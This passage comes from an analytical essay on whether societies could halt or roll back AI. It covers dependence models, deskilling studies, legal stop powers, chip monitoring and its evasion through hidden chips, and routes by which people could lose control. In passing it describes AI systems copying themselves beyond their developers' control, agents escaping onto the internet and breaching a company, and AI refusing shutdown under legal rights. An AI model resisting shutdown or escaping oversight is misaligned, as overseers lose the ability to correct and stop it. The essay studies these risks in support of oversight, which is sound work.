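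A second invented model deals with this kind of dependence. Let *a* be the share of a society's essential tasks that AI performs, from 0 to 1. Let *w* be the pressure against AI that actually reaches the organisations using it, through laws, strikes, boycotts and so on. AI's share rises when

−0.2 + a − w

is positive, and falls when it is negative. The −0.2 represents the trouble of adopting something new. The *a* means that AI becomes harder to do without as it spreads, for instance because fewer people remember the old way of working.

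When AI performs 30% of the tasks, any pressure above 0.1 stops its growth and starts to reverse it. When AI performs all of them (*a* = 1), reversal takes a pressure of more than 0.8. If institutions can transmit a pressure of at most 0.6, however strongly people feel, then a rollback from *a* = 1 is unreachable. Institutions might have such a limit because courts strike down stricter laws, or because companies pay the fines and carry on.

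The society may still be quite responsive. Suppose the size of the expression also sets how fast AI's share changes. At *a* = 0.9, raising the pressure from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the expression from 0.6 to 0.4, so AI spreads a third more slowly. The harder people push for slower adoption, the more it slows, up to the limit, but they can't make AI's share fall.

The point of no return in this society is 0.8. At *a* = 0.79, the maximum pressure of 0.6 just exceeds the 0.59 needed, so AI's share begins to fall. Each fall reduces the pressure needed for the next one, and below 0.2 the share falls with no pressure at all. At *a* = 0.81, the same public with the same institutions can only slow AI's growth. But an event that nobody chose, such as a long outage or the bankruptcy of a large supplier, might bring the share below 0.8, and public pressure could then finish the rollback.

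Temporary events can also help AI spread. At *a* = 0.15 with no pressure either way, the expression is −0.05, so AI's share would shrink. If AI companies offer discounts that act as a negative pressure of 0.1, the expression becomes +0.05 and AI's share grows. Once the share passes 0.2, it will keep growing even if the companies withdraw the discounts.

Two assumptions together make rollback unreachable: the required pressure grows with *a*, and it grows past a fixed limit on what institutions can transmit. If dependence were half as strong, with 0.5*a* in place of *a*, a complete rollback would need a pressure of just over 0.3, and institutions with a limit of 0.6 could always transmit it. The limit might not be fixed either. An angry public can sometimes change its institutions by amending a constitution or giving a government emergency powers, which the model doesn't include.

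The model is also too crude to distinguish a halt from a rollback. In the equation, freezing AI's share requires almost the same pressure as reducing it, whereas in reality a freeze takes nothing away from existing users. The equation also omits the training of new systems. A society at *a* = 1 might still be able to stop the few companies that do the training, so the model supports the claim about rollback much better than the claim about a halt.

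### What happens when people give up AI

The invented model assumes that dependence leads to more dependence. Several researchers have derived this feedback from assumptions about human skill. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population whose members work either alone or with AI. The value of a person's work equals their skill, between 0 and 1, if they work alone, or a benefit *b*, the same for everyone, if they use AI. Skill grows towards 1 with practice and decays towards 0 with reliance on AI. Occasionally, each person looks at a randomly chosen peer and is more likely to copy someone who is doing better.

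In the simplest version, a population of experts adopts AI only if *b* is above 1, meaning that AI-assisted work is better than expert work. A population that already relies on AI returns to unaided work only if *b* falls below a much lower threshold, about 0.32 for Lambiotte's default settings. Between 0.32 and 1, the population stays in whichever state it is already in. The first person to give up AI starts with almost no skill and does poor work. Unless that person relearns quickly, they will probably go back to AI before giving others a reason to follow. The threshold for return therefore depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget. Doubling the relearning speed raises the threshold to 0.49.

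This dependence on history also appears in related models. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), adoption jumps up at one level of benefit and drops back only at a lower one, so a temporary increase in benefit can have a permanent effect. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) proves that its model also has two basins, meaning two sets of starting points that lead to different long-run outcomes.

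Lambiotte's model contains no government, so it doesn't show that a society couldn't reverse its adoption of AI. People in the model change their behaviour one at a time, by looking at one another. If a law made everyone stop using AI at once, everyone's skill would start climbing back towards 1. With the default settings, someone with no skill would reach 0.5 in about three and a half times the average interval between decisions about whether to switch. The population is trapped only as long as its members act separately, though stopping together would mean putting up with a period of bad work.

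Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, are much more pessimistic about removing AI. In their model, learning requires some skill to build on, so people who have lost nearly all of it recover very slowly. They write human capability as H and the share of tasks delegated to AI as D, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

Here α is the speed of learning, β is the speed of forgetting, and ε is a small capacity to relearn from nothing, set at 0.01. The left-hand side is the rate at which capability changes. The (1 − D) means people learn only from tasks they still do themselves.

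Park and colleagues conclude that complete dependence is nearly permanent, with a recovery time of roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α. But this figure assumes that learning never speeds up from its initial rate. If a ban brought delegation to zero and kept it there, then by their own equation people would recover, slowly at first, with human capability rising from zero to one half in about 4.6/α and to nine-tenths in a further 2.2/α. Much of the permanence comes from their separate equation for delegation, in which social pressure can keep everyone delegating even to an AI with no capability at all, and an effective ban would override that pressure.

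Both models therefore show that loss of skill could make a rollback difficult, but neither shows that it makes one impossible for a society that can order a rollback and keep to it. A country that needed ten years to retrain its water engineers would still need water during those years, and a public that had agreed to the rollback might abandon it in the second year.

### Why small changes do not reveal the limit

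Two hypothetical societies, Lowland and Highland, both follow the invented dependence model and differ only in how much pressure their institutions can transmit. Lowland's limit is 0.6 and Highland's is 0.9. AI performs all essential tasks in both, so a rollback needs a pressure of more than 0.8, which only Highland's institutions can transmit.

Suppose that public pressure has never risen above 0.3 in either country. Institutions in both have transmitted all of it, since 0.3 is below either limit. The two countries then have the same laws, the same adoption figures and the same history of companies giving way to complaints. This record is exactly as likely in a country that can reverse course as in one that can't, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether a country can, even if it continued for another fifty years.

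The nine-vote council has the same problem. Suppose its AI members have matched public opinion on a thousand motions in a row. If those motions were typical of the council's business, an observer could be about 95% confident that the AI members depart from public opinion on fewer than 0.3% of such motions. But a motion to shut down the AI members isn't typical, so the thousand matches aren't evidence of how they would vote on it.

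Some evidence would distinguish Lowland from Highland. If AI performed 85% of tasks, reversal would need a pressure of more than 0.65, so a public pressure of 0.7 would succeed in Highland and fail in Lowland. One could also study the institutions themselves to find out why Lowland's stop at 0.6. An engineer can similarly estimate how much weight a bridge will hold from its beams and joints, without driving heavier and heavier lorries over it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend a similar approach, advising organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

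Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with real data. They fitted four models to average mathematics scores in PISA, an international test of school pupils, using seven rounds from 2003 to 2022. Their own model, driven by the spread of smartphones and mobile internet, accounted for 92% of the variation, and a simpler model of gradual decline accounted for 88%. After an adjustment for complexity, the gap was too small for most statisticians to choose between them. But the simpler model predicts that scores would recover after people gave up the technology, while Park and colleagues' model predicts that they would stagnate.

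In a larger comparison covering 15 countries, their model did better against its rivals. But scores collected while internet use was spreading can't show what happens when people stop using it. Park and colleagues do cite a trial in which students whose AI tutor gave hints but not answers showed no decline in performance. That is better evidence that continued practice preserves skill than that skill won't come back once practice has stopped.

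Averages can also hide which way a population is heading. In Lambiotte's simulations, populations with the same adoption and average skill sometimes diverged, with one coming to rely on AI and the other working without it. The outcome depended on how expertise was divided between users and non-users, and on how much it varied among non-users. Two countries could therefore have the same adoption rate and average test score but different prospects of returning to unaided work.

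### When each can leave but not all

People might also see individuals opt out of AI and wrongly conclude that society could roll it back. The philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished individual from collective freedom in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), a paper on the Marxist claim that capitalism forces workers to sell their labour. He imagined ten people in a locked room with one key. Any of them could use it to leave, but the door would then lock behind that person for good. Each is free to leave because none of the others is trying to, but they are not free to leave together.

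Ehring (2020), in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, explains that Cohen used this distinction to support both sides of the dispute, since workers may be free as individuals but unfree as a class. Cohen (1985), in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, again argued that each worker was free to leave the working class, because there were more routes out than workers trying to take them. This argument depends on few workers trying to leave.

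Suppose a hundred firms rely on AI for their accounts, and only ten human bookkeepers are available, each able to serve one firm. Any one firm could give up AI tomorrow. If eight did, all eight would succeed, and there would be no record of a firm trying to leave and failing. But if all hundred tried together, ninety would fail, because each firm's ability to leave depends on most of the others staying.

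The comparison applies to rollbacks much better than to halts, because a halt on training doesn't require users to replace anything. It is also too pessimistic in one respect, because bookkeepers can train other bookkeepers, while the locked room will never have a second key. If each bookkeeper could train two more every year, the ten would become 270 after three years. A rollback that was impossible within a month could then be possible within three years. But if the ten retire before anyone asks them to teach, the firms will have to relearn bookkeeping from old manuals.

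## Checking whether the means to stop AI exist

Researchers can already examine each step needed to halt AI, before the public wants a halt badly enough to test them. If a government decided to stop AI, someone would need the legal power to give the order, and the order would have to bind the people who control the machines. Those people would have to be able to find the machines and switch them off. Inspectors would have to be able to check that they did, though some AI would probably keep running anyway.

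### The off switch

Much of the technical work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Its researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction, and they want an international halt that could last for decades. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) also call for humanity to keep the option of halting, which people can support without sharing this fear. They call this option an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means by which a legitimate authority could stop dangerous AI development and deployment across the world. "Deployment" includes systems already in use, so the off switch covers rollbacks as well as halts.

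Someone can want an off switch for AI to exist without wanting anyone to use it. Barnett and Scher think this should be uncontroversial, and that governments worried about terrorism or war would also have uses for the switch. It could have levels, so that an authority could stop only some activities, or stop them for months instead of decades.

In May 2025, Barnett and Scher wrote that plans for an AI off switch still lacked a concrete goal. They asked whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development the next day could do so, and under what legal powers. They also asked which agency should be in charge, how far powerful models could spread before a switch became useless, and how to protect the switch from a would-be autocrat who might seize it or a misaligned AI that might use it to shut down other AI systems.

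### Who may give the order

Part of the answer about legal powers came in October 2026. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to be able to. His count includes laws that have passed but not yet taken effect. The main powers and duties are these:

| Who can stop something | When | What stops |
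|---|---|---|
| European Commission | At its discretion | A general-purpose model's availability on the EU market |
| National market authorities in the EU | A system presents a risk or persistently breaks certain rules | The system's availability, and in a recall its use |
| Organisations using high-risk AI in the EU | They have reason to think it presents a risk | Their own use of it |
| Head of any central government agency in South Korea | Imminent harm to life or body | The system or service, unless its operator has good cause to refuse |
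| State agencies in Vietnam | A serious incident | The system, by suspension or recall |
| Regulators in China | A provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious | The service |

The Commission's power is the only binding one that applies to general-purpose models, which underlie many different products. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a company to restrict such a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the power covers only the EU market, and a fine does not itself take a model offline. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion, which might be less than it earns from the model in Europe.

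None of the seven binding laws targets the training of new models. In Perez's survey, only voluntary documents, such as the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, deal with stopping development, and no outside authority can enforce them. Lawmakers have therefore done more to prepare for withdrawing products than for stopping training, even though a halt would take less away from the public than a rollback.

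The South Korean power looks the strongest in the table because it applies to systems already running and doesn't depend on the company's own judgement. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build in an emergency shutdown, so an agency could demand a shutdown from a company that had never made one possible. In the EU, the organisation using a high-risk system decides whether there is reason to suspend it, relying on the supplier's instructions.

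Most of these powers also depend on some danger, incident or violation. A public that wanted AI out of its schools because it preferred human teachers would not meet the conditions in South Korea, Vietnam or China, and would need a new law. The lack of an existing power would make a halt slower, but it doesn't show that a halt is impossible, because democracies normally make large changes by passing new laws.

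Governments can also adapt powers written for other purposes. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez found no American AI law that lets an authority halt a running system, but his survey covers only AI rules, so it probably understates what a determined government could do. In July two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Congress had not passed the bill by early October.

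Perez also examined whether people more often lack the legal authority or the technology to stop an AI system. Two language models from rival companies classified 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and he settled some of the cases where they disagreed. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the incidents. In 632 of those, a stop was possible in principle, but people lacked the legal authority in 506 cases and the technology in 126. For systems that acted with little supervision, however, they lacked the technology in 30 of 35 cases.

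The overall result depends heavily on a rule that counted deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as legal gaps. Each incident also concerns one system, and stopping a whole industry is a much larger task. Still, if AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) become more common, new legal powers alone may achieve less than one would expect from the overall figures.

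### Finding and watching the machines

Proposals for a halt usually focus on chips, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised ones, which are easier to find than software. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the measures governments might need and grades how ready each one is. It gives the top grade to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and limiting the computation used in training. It gives the lowest grade, for ideas without a working prototype, to chips that report their own location and to controls built into chips.

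Large data centres are relatively easy to find. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) pointed out that one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home. A site with 50,000 of them therefore uses as much electricity as a town. Companies also tend to announce such sites publicly.

The production of new chips is concentrated too. Scher guessed that about three factories make the main processors, while a month earlier he, Barnett and Abecassis had written of dozens of advanced chip plants. Inspectors could visit all of them in either case. The three also consider a plan to stop making AI chips, which rival countries could verify from satellite images and electricity use without knowing what any chip was computing. Stopping production alone would leave existing chips in use.

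Smaller data centres are much harder to find. Scher proposes that governments require owners to report their chips, then rely on people's respect for the law, ordinary policing and whistleblowers. He admitted that it would be difficult for the United States to verify that China's government had done this, and presumably China would have the same trouble with the United States.

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. Scher described several ways to find out:

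- The chip could report its own work, but the owner might be a government with the skill to tamper with it.
- Inspectors could limit the flow of data between groups of chips, since a large training run needs a lot of it and answering users' questions needs little. This would stop working if developers learned to train models over slow connections.
- Inspectors could repeat a sample of the work the owner declared and see whether the results match.

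He called all this early-stage research. That is hard to reconcile with the paper he had just co-written, which gives its top grade to monitoring or restricting chips at the data-centre level. The grade is reasonable for crude controls, such as cutting the power, but much less reasonable for distinguishing permitted work from forbidden work.

Governments might also need to shut AI down quickly in an emergency. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to designing nuclear reactors for rapid shutdown. It recommends kill switches in AI chips and shutdown procedures for large data centres, but concedes that these would not be enough, because there may be no warning. In one of the worst emergencies, an AI system would have copied itself onto computers its developer doesn't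 control. Barnett and Scher treat how to stop such a system as an open question.

By late 2026, governments and companies had put only parts of this in place:

| Purpose | In place | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Export controls on who may acquire them | International tracking and inspections; chips that report their location |
| Monitoring their use | No binding stop rule in Perez's survey covers the chips or their power supply | International limits on training runs; chips that stop working unless an authority renews their permission |
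| Limiting the spread of models | Some companies offer their most dangerous models only to selected customers | Rules against releasing high-risk models openly; models that run only on particular hardware |
| Emergency shutdown | South Korea's power to demand one; companies' ability to withdraw models they host | The AI Kill Switch Act; advance plans that bind every company involved |

The chips that need renewed permission would make a halt the default, as yearly renewal did in the example of the invented council. Perez adds that much would depend on who decides on renewal and what evidence they have.

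### A development ban that leaves today's chatbots running

If inspectors could reliably tell AI training from ordinary use, a halt might disrupt the public's lives very little. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a ban on advanced AI development could leave chatbots and self-driving cars alone. Few people keep dozens of top-end AI chips at home, so most would notice only that ChatGPT changed less often. But the book's supplement says that which uses could continue would depend on how well inspectors could verify them. If inspectors couldn't tell training from ordinary use, governments would have to shut down a lot of harmless activity or risk letting the training continue.

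*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited AI training by the number of calculations it took, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Nobody could keep AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise models could keep improving without larger training runs.

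These limits would depend heavily on finding hidden chips. Suppose each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do at half its peak low-precision speed. Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach the banned size, so the limit of 16 seems sensible. But they would reach 10²² operations, the size that requires approval, in about a week, so someone could do such a run without owning enough chips to attract an inspector.

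A thousand hidden chips would complete a run of the banned size in about twelve days. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the chips would cost around $31 million. They would use as much electricity as a thousand homes, which is far less conspicuous than the consumption of a town. A single run of that size might not be dangerous, but Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be. The calculation suggests that the treaty's success would depend heavily on finding medium-sized sites, which Scher and colleagues consider hard to locate.

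Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, though advances in AI could weaken it. They also say the political will doesn't exist. Whether the agreement would work is a separate question from whether countries and their citizens would ever accept the sacrifices it requires.

The promise to leave today's AI alone may also become harder to keep the longer governments wait to ban development. In August 2025 Scher said that banning training while letting people use existing models was fine because, as far as he knew, nobody had yet trained a dangerous one. If somebody had, governments would need to restrict the use of existing models as well. His premise has looked weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

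Another difficulty is that a halt on training might not stop gradual disempowerment. The supplement says that, under a ban, people could keep working out how to fit ChatGPT into their lives and the economy. Employers could therefore keep replacing workers with existing models, and people would keep losing the influence that comes from being needed. The halt would only limit how capable the replacements became.

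### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They think a coalition led by both countries could win over or restrain almost everyone else.

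Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, is more guarded. He supports building the capacity to slow or stop AI, and is fairly hopeful that a government could enforce restrictions within its own borders, since governments already ban some kinds of research and serious enforcement usually deters most people. He is more doubtful about agreements between rivals, mainly because training methods keep improving and research into them is much easier to hide than a data centre.

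His estimate of the danger uses a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If it halves every *h* months, someone with a fraction *r* of the leader's computing power will catch up with a leader who has stopped after

*h* × log₂(1/*r*) months.

With *h* = 8, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power catches up in about 27 months, and one with a hundredth in about 53. The study's margin of error for *h* runs from 5 to 14 months, so the first figure could be anywhere from 17 to 47 months. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow research, since experiments need chips too, but thinks AI systems that do research might speed it up. The estimate of *h* also dates from 2024, so the formula is more useful than any particular result.

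Being sure that nobody anywhere was doing such research would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. He also argues that if an agreement eventually let development resume, international inspectors would need to see a developer's most valuable methods to judge whether they were safe, and each country would expect its rivals to learn them. A domestic regulator can more easily keep a company's secrets from its competitors.

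Carlsmith's best guess is that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. He is far less sure about decades. On his view, a two-year pause might well work, but a permanent ban could gradually fail even if everyone who signed it remained sincere.

### What would keep running

Large training runs are the easiest thing to stop. They need a lot of equipment in known places, few companies can afford them, and a run makes no further progress once its chips are off.

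A company can also easily stop a service it hosts, because the model runs on servers that the company or its supplier controls. The June withdrawal is good evidence that this can happen quickly. But customers can move to another company's model, so a rollback would need an order that covered every provider, including foreign ones whose services people can reach online.

Open-weight models are the hardest to stop because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, or weights. The developer can't delete other people's copies. None of the laws or policies in Perez's survey targets the websites that distribute models, and even a law closing all of those sites would not remove copies from private computers. Barnett and colleagues therefore emphasize preventing dangerous models from being released, or from being trained at all.

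It is already too late to recall some fairly capable models, because their weights are public. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both open-weight models exceed the draft treaty's limit on training compute. The treaty could stop anyone from training another like them, but it would not retrieve the existing copies. Any model that ran on 16 chips or fewer would not need to be at a monitored site.

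This rules out a complete rollback more clearly than a large one. A hospital forbidden to use AI could still download a model, but it has managers and auditors and could lose its licence, so it would probably obey. Private individuals and criminals would be harder to stop. The public might therefore be able to remove AI from courts, schools and banks, but not from homes. That would give many people who worry about losing influence over institutions most of what they want.

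Removing AI from an institution can still be complicated, because the work may be spread across several companies. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent, often controlled by different companies: the model, the agent's connections to other software, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips in those servers, and the power supply.

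A hospital might use an AI agent to order medical supplies. The agent's program runs on one company's servers and consults a model on another's. If the model's owner switches off the model, orders the agent has already sent will still go through. If the hospital blocks the agent from its ordering system, the program may try to place orders another way. If the first company shuts down its servers, someone can restart the program elsewhere. Cutting the power might destroy the records of what the agent did.

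No law or policy in Perez's survey provides for stopping an agent at several of these points together. The EU's rules specify who must notify whom about a risk, but they don't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Perez proposes that whoever controls each point should have to keep the ability to stop the agent there, under a plan they all agree to before the system goes into use. He also wants emergency powers over the companies that supply the servers and connections, with a time limit on each order and a quick route of appeal.

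Without such powers, a stop would depend on cooperation. Perez recalls the Conficker worm, a malicious computer program that began spreading in 2008. Containing it took voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses. One participant later said that nobody could force the others to do anything, because they would have quit.

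Conficker was a single program that everyone involved wanted to get rid of. In an AI rollback, many of the companies would lose customers, and the hospital would need to trace every process that used AI, including those inside products it had bought without knowing they contained AI.

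## Weighing dependence, competition and coordination

Suppose the hospital traces every process that uses AI, and every system involved would shut down at once if told to. The order might still never come, or the hospital might reverse it within a week. Gideon Futerman, writing as GideonF, examined this favourable case in the forum post Manheim commented on. He assumes a technical method that makes even very powerful AI systems shut down when asked, without resisting. He then describes eight ways people could still permanently lose their influence.

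On some of these routes, the people with access to the off switch keep power for themselves or give it away. They might come to believe that switching off an AI is wrong, or remove the switch because they fear that a hacker or a fellow board member would use it at a bad moment. On others, competition leads developers to build systems that no longer obey. Four of the routes bear most directly on a halt or rollback:

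- Shutting AI down would cost so much that nobody dares to order it.
- Organisations that use their veto over AI lose out to rivals that never do.
- The people with the switches can't coordinate well enough to stop together.
- The law gives AI systems rights that stand in the way.

Futerman published these as idealised scenarios in an interim post to invite criticism. They show how a shutdown could fail, but how likely that is depends on things he doesn't estimate, such as how long people would need before they could manage without AI.

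### What it costs to switch off

In a hypothetical benefits office, AI decides all 10,000 cases that arrive each day. The office has let most of its caseworkers go. Those who remain could decide 4,000 cases a day without AI, and each month of hiring and retraining would raise that daily capacity by 500 cases.

If the office switches the AI off tomorrow, it falls 6,000 cases behind on the first day. It needs 12 months before its staff can handle new cases as fast as they arrive, and by then about 1.1 million people are waiting. Clearing that queue takes another 12 months if the office keeps adding capacity at the same rate.

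People therefore have to keep wanting the rollback for a year before things stop getting worse, and for two years before the service is back to normal. Switching the AI back on might take an afternoon, and an election during that time could bring in a government that promised to do it.

The same calculation works for any office where capacity grows steadily. If *g* is the number of cases a day that staff can't handle at the start, and *r* is the amount by which their daily capacity grows each day, then

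recovery time = *g*/*r*, and backlog at recovery = *g*²/2*r*.

Here *g* is 6,000 and *r* is about 16.4, or 500 a month. Keeping *r* the same but changing how much staff can do at the start gives these results:

| Cases a day staff can decide at the start | Months until they keep up | Backlog by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 | 2.5 million |
| 4,000 | 12 | 1.1 million |
| 7,000 | 6 | 270,000 |
| 9,500 | 1 | 7,600 |

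Keeping some spare staff greatly reduces the backlog, because the backlog grows with the square of the gap. An office that can decide 7,000 cases a day by itself has half the gap of one that can decide 4,000, and builds up a quarter of the backlog.

The office could also avoid a backlog by handing cases back to its staff only as fast as they can take them. This would still take 12 months, so people would have to keep wanting the rollback for that long, but nobody would wait longer for a decision. Futerman is concerned that shutting down thoroughly integrated AI would be catastrophic, which is much more plausible for a sudden shutdown than for a phased one. But a phased rollback would be too slow if people want AI gone because it is dangerous now.

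An organisation could estimate its capacity without AI, and how long retraining would take, before anyone asks for a rollback. It could turn the AI off for a day and count the cases staff get through, though they may not be able to keep up that pace for months. It could time how long new recruits take to become competent. It would also need to check that people can operate the equipment. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that autonomous vehicles may have no steering wheels, and that industrial control systems run by AI may have no human interfaces. In a factory with no such interfaces, even retrained staff could not run the equipment without AI until engineers rebuilt the controls.

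### Whether people lose the skill

The benefits office lost capacity by dismissing people, and the staff who remain might also get worse at the work. In *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use "AI lock-in" to mean excessive reliance that erodes people's skills and leaves them vulnerable when AI becomes unavailable. They think it is already emerging for individuals, societies and nations, and that service disruptions or geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. Their scenarios for how it might escalate range from fading personal skills to failures of national infrastructure. *Brainrot* (2026) reviews studies that link over-reliance on generative AI to a higher risk of cognitive decline, and argues that leading AI initiatives and conferences have neglected the problem.

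Some of the most direct measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

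The study was observational, so the fall could have several other explanations. The patients differed before and after, and Zhou thinks some of that difference probably remained after Budzyń's team adjusted for it. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might instead have changed their habits.

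Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the finding but call it "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to the rest, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. A hospital could also use these records to judge how well it would cope with a rollback. Budzyń's team replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needs rigorous trials.

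A Norwegian trial tested what happens when AI is gone altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. This is how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
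| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did their unaided examinations, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. Their study is also closer to a rollback, in which doctors would stop using AI altogether.

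The trial is only modestly reassuring, however. AI hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. The margin of error for this group also includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

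Even if the Polish result is entirely due to lost skill, losing staff would probably hurt the benefits office more than losing skill. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is about a fifth. If the office had kept all its caseworkers and they had become a fifth slower, they could still decide 8,000 cases a day and would catch up with new cases in four months. The office needs 12 months because it no longer employs enough people. Assessing whether a rollback is still possible therefore requires counting trained staff as well as testing their skills.

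Retraining also requires somebody who still knows the work. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how a community could lose that knowledge. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which the community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who work things out for themselves learn about their own situation and add a little to the general knowledge. AI advice tailored to their situation improves their current decisions but gives them less reason to make that effort, so the community accumulates less general knowledge for future decisions.

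If people readily cut back their effort and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, although some survives if AI can generate new knowledge without people. General knowledge also makes learning more rewarding, so a community that has lost it has less reason to start learning again. In such a community, the estimate of 500 extra cases a month at the benefits office could be far too optimistic.

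Acemoglu and colleagues point to falling activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turn to AI for the same help. The decline is evidence that people are adding less to one shared store of knowledge, but it is far short of a collapse. In their model, policies that pool human knowledge better make a collapse less likely, and deliberately making AI's personal advice less precise can do so too.

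### Entrenchment and the law

Soon after the benefits office adopted AI, its staff could still decide 9,500 cases a day, so a rollback would have meant a month of delays. But hardly anyone would have had a reason to want one then. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology's harms may be hard to foresee while it is still easy to control, and that control becomes difficult once the technology is entrenched. *Why do we need social singularity?* similarly notes that some harms become clear only after a technology is deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels and climate change.

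Collingridge's argument doesn't imply that control becomes impossible. An office can make AI deployment easier to reverse later by keeping trained staff while it waits to learn what the harms are, but it then pays wages for work that AI could do more cheaply.

Entrenchment also creates groups who want AI to stay. Futerman expects those who profit from AI to lobby for laws and customs that deepen dependence. They might at first oppose a shutdown because it would cost them money, and later oppose it on principle, even if keeping AI had become more expensive. They could also exaggerate the dangers of switching off so that the public never agreed to it. The benefits office could easily have this problem, because its AI supplier would be the obvious expert on how long a rollback would take and would have an incentive to overestimate.

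Well-meant regulation can have a similar effect if its scope is too narrow. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, argues that regulating only direct environmental impacts reinforces present systems because it gives nobody an incentive to develop fundamentally different ones.

Futerman's legal route goes further, because the law would protect the AI systems themselves. A legislature might grant them a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, perhaps out of concern for their welfare. Obedience to the law would then lead AI systems to refuse some shutdown orders. Other laws might let AI systems own property or vote, or permit companies in which no human has even nominal authority.

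Legislatures can repeal laws, so Futerman doesn't think a legal right would usually be enough by itself. The right would be harder to remove if AI systems had political representation, or if it was in a constitutional clause that forbids its own amendment. Repeal might also come too late if nobody could switch the systems off by then. This is the most speculative of the four routes. The binding laws in Perez's survey instead require people to stop AI in certain circumstances or to be able to stop it.

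### When rivals keep going

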